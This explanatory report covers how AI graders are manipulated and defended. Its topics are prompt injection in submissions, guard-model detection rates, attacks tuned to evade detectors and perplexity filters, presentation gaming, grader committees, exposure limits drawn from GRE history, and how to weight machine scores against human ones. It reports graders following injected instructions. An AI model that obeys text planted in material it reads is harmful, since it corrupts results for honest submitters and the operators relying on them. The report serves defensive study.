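A guard model is a separate model that screens the submission before grading, or the grader's output afterwards. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested several guard models without training them further. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, performed best. It caught 94% of the hand-written instructions, 88% of those another model had refined and 78% of the forged examples. OSS-Guard, which checks text against a written policy, caught 96% of the hand-written instructions but only 6.5% of the refined ones and 3.3% of the forged examples. An operator who tested only hand-written instructions would therefore have preferred OSS-Guard.

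PIGuard's performance also depended on the material. It caught only about 75% of attacks of any kind in school essays, and about half of the forged examples in one set of science answers. Its reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about one honest answer in 200, a problem that grows as manipulation becomes rarer.

To compare guards with warnings, the researchers gave every flagged answer the score it had earned before manipulation and recalculated the success rates.

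| Grader | Hand-written instructions, warning | Hand-written instructions, PIGuard | Forged examples, warning | Forged examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

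PIGuard did better in every case, but the comparison makes it look better than it would in practice, because a real operator doesn't have the unmanipulated answer and must either cut out the injected text or ask a person to grade the work.

Deleting text is risky when the submission is about prompt injection. A guard that deletes every quoted attack from a security paper removes part of its evidence, and the grader may then mark the paper down for the omission. A safer guard automatically deletes only text that is both hidden and addressed to the grader, and leaves anything visible for a person to review.

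Detectors that need less computation performed badly. Some measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, on the theory that an inserted attack will read oddly. In the RobustJudge tests, where half of the submissions were manipulated, two perplexity filters were right 48% and 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Asking a general language model whether a submission contained an attempt to manipulate the grader gave 66% accuracy. But judging by the figures, this method also flagged about a third of the honest submissions, too many for any large exam to use it to reject answers.

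An output guard looks for signs of manipulation in the grader's reasoning. Li, Filippov and colleagues noticed that graders under attack often wrote that they were following an updated instruction. The guard works only if the grader writes out its reasoning, and it probably works less well against forged examples, which give the grader ordinary-looking justifications to imitate.

Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose another output check, to be used alongside a comparison of file and page. The operator makes several slightly altered copies of a submission by paraphrasing or shuffling its text, and has the grader assess each. Small changes tend to break injected instructions, so large differences between the outputs suggest an attack. A grader's outputs also vary on honest work, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than that normal variation, and each extra copy requires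 another grading.

### Detecting and grading in separate steps

An operator without a specialised guard can use a general model for screening. Zhou and colleagues first had a single model, DeepSeek-Chat, look for injected instructions and then score the paper in the same response. It detected 99 of 100 attacks. The attacks had raised the average score from 7.06 to the maximum of 10, and this screening brought it back to 7.27.

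Despite that average, 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their unmanipulated versions, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below. Recognising an attack evidently didn't stop it from influencing the score, and in some cases the model seems to have overcorrected.

The researchers then separated the two jobs. One call to the model found the injected text, software removed it, and another call scored the cleaned paper. Detection fell to 88% at first, but rose to 97% when the researchers told the detector it was acting as a reviewer. Only three papers then remained more than 1.5 points too high, and none was more than 1.5 points too low. Separation is worth the extra call per paper because it avoids 17 badly undermarked papers.

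### Attacks adapted to the defence

These detection rates come mostly from attacks whose writers weren't trying to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues also told a model to write a new instruction for each paper that would evade the detector. The combined detect-and-score defence caught only 24 of 100, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points too high. Evasion did make the attacks weaker, since the average score rose only to 8.11 and most of the undetected instructions raised scores by less than 1.5 points. They didn't report the same test for the separated version, so its 97% may not hold against an attacker who knows about it.

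Other detectors have the same problem. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for effective text while keeping it natural enough to pass a perplexity filter. Three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of its attacks. Gharami and colleagues summarise a broader study by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks for 12 published defences against injection and related tricks. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers proposing those defences had often reported attack success rates near zero.

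Li, Xu and colleagues tried a series of standard attacks on PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service run by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and none worked. They then succeeded by combining text that a program had optimised for high scores with a long, meaningless ending. In their example, a submission that deserved almost nothing received 8 out of 10. A larger version of the service withstood longer endings, but its scores rose sharply once the ending approached 2,000 letters. A length limit might have blocked this particular attack, with little effect on anyone whose work fits within it.

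### Several graders

Using several different models means that an attacker has to mislead more than one of them. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of security in AI graders, and the strongest defence they report from one set of experiments is a committee of graders. The three studies they class as mitigation are about detecting machine-made scores, policing custom chatbots and explaining software vulnerabilities, and none of them deals with manipulated submissions.

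The experiments, from Maloyan and Namiot's *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), used committees of three, five or seven models that decided verdicts by majority vote and took the median of numerical scores. The median is a better choice than the mean here. If six graders give a paper 5 and a manipulated seventh gives it 10, the mean rises to 5.7 while the median stays at 5. An attacker generally has to move at least four of the seven scores to move the median.

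Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that a seven-model committee cut the attack success rate to 19.3%, from 73.8% for the small model Gemma-3-4B alone, the most vulnerable grader in the study. The same kind of attack succeeded against GPT-4 alone 45.7% of the time, so an operator who already uses a stronger model should expect a smaller improvement.

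The benefit depends on the members' quality and on how differently they fail. Suppose an attack misleads each grader with probability *p*, independently of the others. It wins a majority of seven with probability

*P* = Σ (from *j* = 4 to 7) C(7, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁷⁻ʲ

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* graders out of seven. If *p* is 30%, *P* is about 13%. If *p* is 73.8%, *P* is about 92%, so seven graders as weak as Gemma-3-4B would be worse than one. Maloyan accordingly attributes the improvement over Gemma to the variety of the committee.

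Real graders don't fail independently. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks that worked on one model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so a committee will usually protect less than the formula predicts. Models from different developers are better than several versions of one model. Seven graders cost about seven times as much as one, but their disagreement is also useful, because a paper that gets one 10 and six 5s deserves a closer look.

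### Comparing submissions in pairs

A grader can also compare two submissions and choose the better one, so it can judge a manipulated submission against an honest one. Li, Xu and colleagues found that an attack combining several tricks raised the scores of all the translations that OpenChat-3.5 graded individually. When it graded in pairs, it failed to choose the reference translation only 28% of the time.

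The two figures measure different things. If a bad translation's score rises from 2 to 4 when the grader scores it alone, the attack counts as a success, but the translation would still lose to a good one in a pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison didn't always help. When Mistral-7B judged summaries, the same attack succeeded 90% of the time with single scores and 97.5% of the time with pairwise comparison.

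Al Masoud and colleagues explain that fixed phrases tend to work less well in pairwise comparisons because the attacker doesn't know whether the manipulated text will come first or second, and wording that helps in one position may hurt in the other. The JudgeDeceiver attack overcomes this by optimising its text for every position, and its average success rate was between 89% and 99% when the judge chose among responses. Pairwise comparison is therefore more useful against copied wording than against a skilled attacker.

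Comparing every pair among *n* submissions in both orders is also expensive, since it takes *n*(*n* − 1) gradings, or 9,900 for 100 submissions. An operator can save money by comparing each submission with a few fixed samples of known quality. This also suits exams better, since a licensing board needs to know whether a candidate meets a standard, which a ranking doesn't show. The samples should stay private so that submitters don't learn what they have to beat.

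### Why presentation gaming gets through

If a paper's abstract has been cleverly reworded to influence the grader, comparing the file with its visible pages turns up nothing to remove, because the two match. A guard model that checks for instructions addressed to the grader also finds none. The grader can follow its own instructions to treat the whole paper as data and still be swayed by the description of two datasets as complementary.

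Grading with a committee of models may reduce presentation gaming, because abstracts tuned on one model succeed less often on others. But models that all give higher scores to confident framing will make the same error, and an author can tune the text on several models at once. Pairwise comparison can increase the effect of gaming if the better-presented of two equally substantive papers wins.

The operator could try to remove the advantage by having a model rewrite every submission in the same plain style before grading. But the model may change what a paper claims, as the failed rewrites in *Ranking Agreement* showed. The grader would then judge honest authors on claims they hadn't made.

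## Limiting what submitters can learn about the grader

To tune a paper to a grader, an author has to find out what the grader rewards. Exam programmes have a similar problem, because a question is a fair test only if the candidate hasn't seen it before, and everyone who answers it can describe it to the next person. Testing specialists call such advance knowledge *pre-knowledge*. In *What Is Examinee Pre-Knowledge (and How Do You Stop It?)*, an article for the test-security company Caveon, Foster points out that a cheat doesn't need to know a high percentage of the questions to benefit.

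Exposure is how much submitters have been able to learn about the questions, the rubric or the grader. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* describes two common measures for exam questions. The item exposure rate is the share of candidates who see a particular question, and the test overlap rate is the average share of questions that two candidates have in common.

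### The GRE in 1994

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions test for American graduate schools, run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In November 1993 ETS introduced a computerised version that chose each question based on the candidate's performance so far. ETS offered the paper version four times a year with new questions each time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). The computerised version was available almost every day, so it had to reuse questions. ETS used its first pool of questions for about 11 months, according to Judge Motz in a later lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997).

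In the second half of 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the GRE. It compiled a list of about 200 questions from what they remembered, and told the Los Angeles Times that the list covered 70% to 80% of the test. Kaplan's GRE director said he had simply asked people to remember what they could. A group that divided the questions among its members could probably have compiled the list with fewer people.

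Kaplan gave ETS the list in December, and ETS suspended the computerised test for the last week of the month. From February to August 1995, it offered the test only two or three weeks a month. It also began rotating its question pools, sped up work on new ones, and studied how much advance knowledge would raise a score. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) mentions plans for hundreds more questions and quotes a claim that anyone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions. ETS denied that candidates could have cheated by memorising questions, but the same worry about memorisation leads testing programmes to limit how soon and how often people can retake an exam.

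*ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised testing, quotes court documents in which two of ETS's own test developers warned of this danger a year before the launch. They feared that a group of candidates would memorise parts of the pool and combine what they knew.

### Capping how often a question appears

Adaptive testing software picks the question expected to reveal most about the candidate, so it tends to overuse the best questions and hardly ever use some others, as *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (2001) explains. *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection* (Huebner, 2012) finds the same problem in pass-or-fail exams, where the software favours questions that best separate candidates near the pass mark.

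A standard remedy, the Sympson-Hetter method, adds a lottery between selecting a question and showing it. Let *P*(*S*) be the probability that the software selects a question for a candidate, and *K* the probability that it then shows the question. The exposure rate is

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*S*) × *K*

The programme sets a maximum exposure rate, *r*, and simulates the exam to estimate *P*(*S*) for each question. If *P*(*S*) is above *r*, it sets *K* to *r*/*P*(*S*); otherwise, it sets *K* to 1. When a question loses its lottery, the software moves to the next-best question for that candidate and runs the lottery again.

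Suppose a test consists of one question from a pool of four, and *r* is 40%. In a simulation of 100 candidates, question A is the best choice for 60, B for 30, C for 10 and D for none. A is over the limit, so its *K* becomes 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. In the second simulation, the lottery gives A to about 40 of the 60 candidates. If B is the next-best question for the other 20, B is now selected for 50 candidates and needs a *K* of 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the third simulation, 10 candidates get C instead of B, and every question is within the limit.

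| Simulation | Candidates shown A | B | C | D | Adjustment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | *K* for A = 0.67 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | *K* for B = 0.80 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | None |

The chance that two candidates get the same question falls from 46% to 36%. But 26 of the 100 candidates no longer get the most informative question for them, so a real test would need to be longer to measure as precisely. D still goes unused because the method limits overuse but doesn't promote neglected questions. Van der Linden and Choi, in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, refine a newer method that automatically updates the probabilities to keep exposure below the cap.

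A cap does much less against an organised group. If each candidate has probability *r* of seeing a question, the probability that at least one of *n* candidates sees it is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a team of 22, that probability is 99% with a cap of 20% and 68% with a cap of 5%. According to FairTest, one ETS test designer had warned that "[N]o amount of exposure control" could rule out such a group. Programmes therefore also have to retire whole question pools before a stolen list becomes useful.

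### From questions to graders

An institution that uses one AI grader with one set of instructions has a pool of one and an exposure rate of 100%. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reviews economic theory that favours some unpredictability. In one model, by Braverman and Garg, the best balance between accurate decisions and effort wasted on gaming requires some randomness in the evaluation.

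An operator could keep several graders and choose one at random for each submission, capping the share each grader marks. This can be unfair because some graders are stricter than others. The GRE's scoring adjusted for how hard each candidate's questions were, and an operator could similarly adjust for strictness by first having all the graders mark a common set of submissions. Having every grader mark every submission avoids this problem, but it costs more and exposes all the graders to submitters at once.

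A simpler method is for the operator to change the grader between exam sittings or submission rounds, but never during one, so that everyone in a round is graded to the same standard. The operator should change it sooner if the grading instructions leak. Each new grader needs its own manipulation trial and score thresholds.

These measures work less well for AI graders than for exams, because exam questions stay secret until someone leaks them, while many AI graders run on models that anyone can rent. A submitter who guesses the right model can practise on it without the institution's limits. The institution can hide only its choice of model and its own additions, such as the instructions and any marked examples.

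### Trial gradings and feedback

A trial grading shows submitters how the grader responds before they submit for real. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes limiting a similar kind of test, in which people affected by an automated decision could change details of their case, such as a gap in employment, and see whether the outcome changed. They would get 50 queries per decision, of which standard checks for discrimination would use 10 to 15. The paper argues that 50 queries are enough to contest a decision but too few to reconstruct a complex system. It also proposes a limit of ten queries a month across all applications. If both limits applied, using all 50 queries would take five months.

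A limit of 50 would be far too high for essays or papers, because a submitter can raise a score without reconstructing the grader. Yang and colleagues' program collected three reviews of the original paper and three of each revision for up to eight rounds, or at most 27 reviews, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. A limit of 50 would stop only less efficient methods, such as the one in Kaneko (2026), *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, which rewords the abstract using only the scores. Yang and colleagues say that method takes more than 2,000 model calls per paper.

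One or two trial gradings should be enough for an honest author to find out whether the grader has misread something. A limit on trial gradings should cover near-identical submissions from different accounts, because a group can pool its trials.

The kind of feedback also matters. Hatzel and colleagues gave their editing model ideal conditions for practice, since the same model with the same instructions wrote both the practice reviews and the final ones. The edits still had only a small effect, perhaps because the procedure kept revisions even when they lowered the score. This suggests that practice feedback should contain comments but no score. Submitters could still search for the best version, though more slowly, by having another model judge which of two reviews is more favourable. Yang and colleagues' program used both such comparisons and scores.

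Detailed comments help attackers. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that attempts to get vulnerable code past an AI reviewer succeeded 11.9% of the time when the reviewer gave only a verdict and 20.8% when it explained its objections. But an earlier study they cite found that explanations also helped honest revision, raising the success rate for rejected code from 8% to 21%.

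Suppose both results hold for the same reviewer and 5% of contributors are malicious. For every 1,000 rejected submissions, explanations would then lead to about 124 more successful honest revisions and four or five more successful attacks. Even one of those attacks might do too much damage in security-critical software, but in a classroom it would be hard to justify withholding reasons from 95% of students to hinder the other 5%.

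### How much secrecy protects

Li, Filippov and colleagues provide some support for returning only scores. They blame the weakness of their automatically refined instructions on receiving scores without explanations, since the refinement method was designed to learn from written replies. But they didn't test the same method with fuller feedback. The hand-written instructions and forged examples used no feedback, so restricting feedback would not have weakened them.

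Concealing which model grades the submissions gives partial protection against rewording. When Yang and colleagues tuned the wording of papers on one model and had a different model review them, the average score gain fell from 1.42 points to 0.88. Most of the gain remained when both were Claude models, but it averaged only 0.57 when one was a Claude model and the other a GPT model.

Hiding the rubric seems to help much less. Papers tuned to the ICLR guidelines gained 1.20 points on that conference's ten-point scale (13% of its range), and 0.60 and 0.53 points on the six-point scales of two other conferences (12% and 11%). Scores on different scales aren't strictly comparable. The three conferences also use similar criteria, so hiding a very unusual rubric might give more protection.

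The results for different models are a good reason to keep a second grader hidden. It should come from a different developer, and submitters should get no trial gradings or feedback from it. Honest improvements should raise both graders' scores, while tuning a submission to the official grader should mostly raise that grader's score. On a single paper, a difference of less than a point could easily be ordinary disagreement between models. But if the average gap widens over hundreds of submissions, submitters have probably learned how to influence the official grader, and the operator should replace it.

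Some organisers have chosen to give authors more access to AI feedback. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced a plan to let authors get feedback on drafts from an advanced AI system until a few days before the deadline. ICML also allowed reviewers broad use of language models if the authors consented, so some authors could have practised on a system similar to their reviewer's. Still, an official service gives all authors an opportunity that would otherwise go only to those with the money and skill to build their own.

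### What secrecy costs

Submitters need to know what standard they have to meet. A student who doesn't know that a third of the marks are for evidence can't plan her essay properly, and a secret rubric favours students who hear about it from friends.

People also need reasons to appeal. The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reported that ETS would not release scored computerised tests, so candidates couldn't challenge an answer or a score. Kaplan's disclosure increased support for applying New York's Truth-in-Testing law to adaptive exams, which would give all candidates equal access to past questions. FairTest's *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* reported that exam makers sued to overturn the law and threatened to cancel many sittings in the state. They did have something to lose, because they can't reuse a published question. An AI grader's instructions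 are much easier to replace than hundreds of questions, so its operator has less excuse for refusing to give reasons once the results are out.

Outsiders also need to check the grader, since the operator may be wrong about its security. In May 1994, ETS assured a New York Senate committee that the GRE used "many pools of questions simultaneously", when it was using one. Motz called the assurance "ill-founded", but the committee had no easy way to discover that it was wrong.

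ETS first thanked Kaplan for its work and then sued it for copyright infringement. Motz wrote that Kaplan would have done nothing wrong if it had only reported the problem, but that a court might find its publicity campaign unfair. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan settled in January 1998, paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. According to the judge, ETS had corrected the flaw by then. FairTest objected that no outsider had verified the larger pools. Its *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* argues that a later case involving the website Scoretop showed that reused questions were still a risk. An operator who wants to hear about weaknesses should give independent testers permission in advance and agree with them on how they will report what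 they find.

### Public rubrics and delayed release

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private, including its questions and answer keys, while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that its scores are meaningful. Their main precedent is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

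The operator of an AI grader can make a similar compromise by publishing the rubric, its weights and the results of manipulation trials, while keeping the model, the exact instructions and the second grader private. Publishing the rubric probably gives submitters little extra advantage, since tuned papers also did well under other conferences' guidelines. But because the rest is private, submitters have to trust that the operator used the same grader for everyone and didn't alter it after seeing their work.

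Delayed release reduces the need for trust. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose it as part of PeerBench, a system for testing AI models. Test writers keep their questions secret until the models run, but publish a *hash* of the questions and answers beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost always changes if even one letter of the text does. PeerBench later reveals a random subset of the questions so that others can check them against the hashes. It retires a fixed share of questions every round and never reuses any that have become public.

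An operator could treat a grader's instructions in the same way. Before submissions open, the operator publishes the hash of a file containing the model version, instructions and settings. The file should also contain a long random string, or submitters could hash likely guesses until one matched. After the results come out, the operator releases the file and writes new instructions for the next round. People who want to appeal can then see how the grader worked, but submitters can no longer rewrite their submissions to suit it.

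The hash proves that nobody changed the file, but not that the operator used that file for every submission. An auditor could regrade a sample to check, provided the model is still available. PeerBench, a proposal with a prototype, would run tests in a sealed environment and keep signed logs, but it has no record of resisting determined cheating.

Delayed release also can't stop a leak through the company that runs the model. Truong and colleagues warn that a developer can log any test question sent to its servers and later train on it. A grader's private instructions are also sent to the servers of the company that runs it, so an operator evaluating AI companies' products shouldn't rent its grader from one of those companies.

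## Combining machine scores with human judgement

Filters and secrecy don't stop all manipulation, so an operator also has to decide how much the AI grader's score should count and how people should use it.

### Four ways to use a machine score

The simplest arrangement is to use the machine score as the final result. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, give the example of PTE Academic, a large-scale test with fully automated scoring. Under this arrangement, any manipulation that gets past the defences directly affects the result, as do the grader's ordinary errors.

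Those errors can be large. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly all the papers and the other two accepted about two-thirds, although the conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. The newest model was GPT-5, and none of the six was given a target acceptance rate. A stricter pass mark might have fixed part of the problem, but only if the scores ranked the papers sensibly.

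The law may also rule this arrangement out. Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk and require human oversight. Karjus and colleagues conclude that member states can't grade high-stakes exams automatically without meaningful human control.

An AI grader can also sort submissions so that people read only some of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe Agents4Science, a conference that treats AI systems as both authors and reviewers, where three models review each paper and human experts then look at those scoring above 4.0. The experts can catch a bad paper with an inflated score, but they never see a good paper that the models scored too low. If the experts also read a random sample of the low-scoring papers, they could estimate how many good ones the sorting misses.

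In the remaining two arrangements, a person scores every submission. In *contributory scoring*, the final score is the average of a human score and a machine score. In *check scoring*, only human scores count, and machine scores are used to identify which of them need a second opinion.

### Check scoring and contributory scoring on the GRE

ETS has used both methods to score GRE essays with e-rater, an automated program much older than today's language models. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the check-scoring version. One person and e-rater each scored the essay, and the human score stood if the two agreed closely enough. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and the candidate received the average of the two human scores. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the permitted gap in 2015 was half a point on a scale from 0 to 6.

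Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) then argued for contributory scoring on the same essays. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, the later rule gives a candidate the average of the human and machine scores if they "closely agree", and the average of two human scores otherwise.

Suppose an essay deserves a 4, any second reader would give it a 4, and both methods allow a gap of half a point.

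| Case | First human | Machine | Check scoring | Contributory scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest essay | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Slightly inflated machine score | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| Greatly inflated machine score | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0, after second reading | 4.0, after second reading |
| Lenient human, honest essay | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5, after second reading | 4.5, after second reading |
| Lenient human, inflated machine score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

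With contributory scoring, manipulation can lift the result at most a quarter of a point above the human score, because a wider gap between the machine and human scores brings in a second reader. Check scoring doesn't quite remove the incentive to manipulate, as the last two rows show. A candidate who gets a lenient reader gains half a point by inflating the machine score, because the inflated score hides the reader's mistake.

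Check scoring works well even when the grader is wrong about everyone. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), Breyer, Attali and colleagues deliberately biased e-rater to imitate training it on weaker candidates. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before, presumably because people read more of the essays twice. The bias therefore cost ETS money but did not harm the scores. Manipulation is harder to handle, because a submitter will only try to push the machine score towards a generous human score.

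Agreement between human and machine scores is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Barkaoui and Woodworth point out, a person and a scoring program can give an essay the same mark for different reasons. Research they cite found that e-rater penalised language errors less than people did, gave too much credit for organisation and sometimes gave too little for content. E-rater could give a well-organised essay with little content the same score that a person gives a thoughtful but untidy one.

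Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found notable gaps between machine and human scores for certain demographic groups. Contributory scoring includes part of such a gap in the candidate's final score, while check scoring mostly means that candidates in those groups get a second reader more often.

### Setting the threshold

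The permitted gap has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary disagreement. In Estonia's upper secondary essay exam, two people mark each essay independently, and a third reads it if their marks differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 appeals in 2024, 60% led to a higher mark, so two readers can clearly both be wrong even when their marks are within 30% of each other. The rate for all essays is probably lower, because students who appeal usually have some reason to.

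A simple calculation shows how much manipulation a threshold on the gap between machine and human scores can catch. Suppose that on a ten-point scale an honest submission's machine score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its human score a standard deviation of 1, with both centred on the right answer. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12. Manipulation raises the machine score, by about 1.3 points for the successful rewritten abstracts and 3 points for injected instructions when the reviewer was undefended.

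| Gap that triggers another reading | Honest submissions read again | Inflated by 1.3 points | Inflated by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 point | 37% | 63% | 96% |
| More than 2 points | 7% | 27% | 81% |

A two-point threshold catches most crude injections and requires rereading only a modest share of honest work, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the reworded papers. Catching most of those would require rereading more than a third of honest work.

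Querying only the cases where the machine score is higher has drawbacks, even though manipulators want high scores. Under check scoring, it would leave lenient human readers unchecked, because their scores tend to be above the machine's. Under contributory scoring, it would lower honest submitters' results on average, because the operator would discard the grader's errors in their favour and keep the errors against them.

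### Why a manipulable score deserves less weight

Averaging the machine and human scores weights them equally, which is an arbitrary choice. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study how heavily to rely on data that people can distort, such as the web pages that a search engine ranks. Their main result is that the evaluator should commit to relying on such data less than the data seem to justify.

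A version of their model with grading noise shows why. Let *q* be a submission's quality, with variance 1, and let *e* be noise in the grading, with variance 0.25. Submitters differ in their gaming ability *g*, which has variance 0.5. All three are independent, and each measures the distance from its own average. The evaluator multiplies the score by a weight *w* to estimate quality. Submitters put more into gaming when the score counts for more, so the score is

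*s* = *q* + *wg* + *e*

The evaluator's error is *ws* − *q*, and its average square is

*L*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)² + 0.25*w*² + 0.5*w*⁴ = 1.25*w*² + 0.5*w*⁴ − 2*w* + 1

The fourth-power term comes from gaming. A higher weight on the machine score both encourages gaming and increases its effect on the result, so the weight enters the term twice before squaring. Gaming makes the result less accurate because submitters differ in how much they game. If everyone inflated their scores equally, the evaluator could subtract the same amount from each.

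Without gaming, the 0.5*w*⁴ term disappears and the best weight is 0.80, with an average squared error of 0.20. If the evaluator keeps that weight after submitters start gaming, the error doubles to 0.40.

The obvious response is to collect new scores, compare them with the true quality of the work, and re-estimate the weight. The best weight for a given set of scores is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score, which here is 1/(1.25 + 0.5*w*²). Submitters adapt to the new weight, the evaluator re-estimates it, and the process repeats until re-estimating no longer changes the weight. This happens at a weight of about 0.68, where the error is 0.324.

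Minimising *L*(*w*) directly gives a lower weight. Setting the derivative, 2.5*w* + 2*w*³ − 2, to zero gives about 0.61 and an error of 0.314.

| Evaluator's approach | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 0.80 | 0.405 |
| Re-estimates after submitters adapt | 0.68 | 0.324 |
| Allows for the effect of the weight on gaming | 0.61 | 0.314 |

The evaluator who re-estimates the weight finds the best way to read the scores at the current level of gaming, but ignores that a lower weight would make gaming less worthwhile. A weight of 0.68 already fits the data as well as possible, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, while the reduction in gaming makes every score more informative.

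The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once the evaluator adopts 0.61 and gaming falls, a new estimate is about 0.70, and an analyst who didn't know the reason for the lower figure would recommend raising the weight. The evaluator therefore has to fix the weight in advance and ignore that advice.

In this example most of the improvement comes from re-estimating, and the commitment adds little. Frankel and Kartik's example, which has no noise and more variation in gaming ability, gives weights of 0.68 and 0.59. They show that committing can help far more when the best gamers tend to do the worst work. But the argument for committing assumes that submitters respond to this evaluator, as authors might to a leading conference. A small employer whose applicants polish their résumés for hundreds of companies can't reduce the polishing by giving it less weight, so it might as well use the re-estimated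 weight.

Frankel and Kartik also suggest shifting weight towards whatever is harder to manipulate, which for many operators will be a human score. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds a human score that nobody can game but that is twice as noisy as the machine score, with a noise variance of 0.5. Without gaming, the best weights are 0.57 for the machine score and 0.29 for the human one. With gaming, they are 0.43 and 0.38, and the average squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.31 for the machine score alone and 0.33 for the human score alone. Even a fairly unreliable human score is therefore well worth adding, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the machine score.

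A second AI grader is a poor substitute, because Baumann, Pei and colleagues found that AI reviewers agree with one another excessively.

### Whether the human score is independent

A person who has seen the machine score may move their own score towards it. Suppose a paper deserves 4 out of 10, a manipulated grader gives it 8, and a gap of more than two points triggers another reading. An independent reader gives the paper 4, and the four-point gap triggers that reading. A reader who sees the 8 first might give it 6.5, which leaves a gap of only 1.5. The paper then gets no further reading, and its average is 7.25 instead of the 6 it would have with the independent reader's score.

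Some supposedly human scores come from AI. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, which classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and only 43% as entirely human. Such detectors make mistakes, but if close to a fifth of reviews are fully AI-generated, a trick that fools the official AI grader may also distort the human scores used to check it.

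In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of AI-assisted reviewing on real decisions at ICLR 2024. Using an AI-text detector, they estimated that reviewers had AI assistance with at least 15.8% of the conference's 28,028 reviews. Scores in these reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers.

They then matched pairs of papers on similar topics that had the same number of reviews and identical scores on all but one. The remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper in each pair and human for the other. The conference was 3.1 percentage points more likely to accept the paper with the AI-assisted review. When the other scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the acceptance line, the difference was 4.9 points, from a baseline of 73.6% for papers with only human reviews.

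These results show that a little extra leniency in one review can affect the final decision, even though a senior committee member weighs all the reviews. They don't show that AI changed anyone's mind, because reviewers who use a chatbot may be more lenient to begin with, and the detector can't distinguish a reviewer who asked for help with grammar from one who asked for an opinion.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) offers some evidence that people keep part of their own judgement when they review with AI. Across more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers than human reviews were. Reviews that the researchers generated entirely with AI were much worse, with scores in such a narrow range that they barely distinguished good papers from bad. Reviewers who used AI must therefore have corrected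 much of this.

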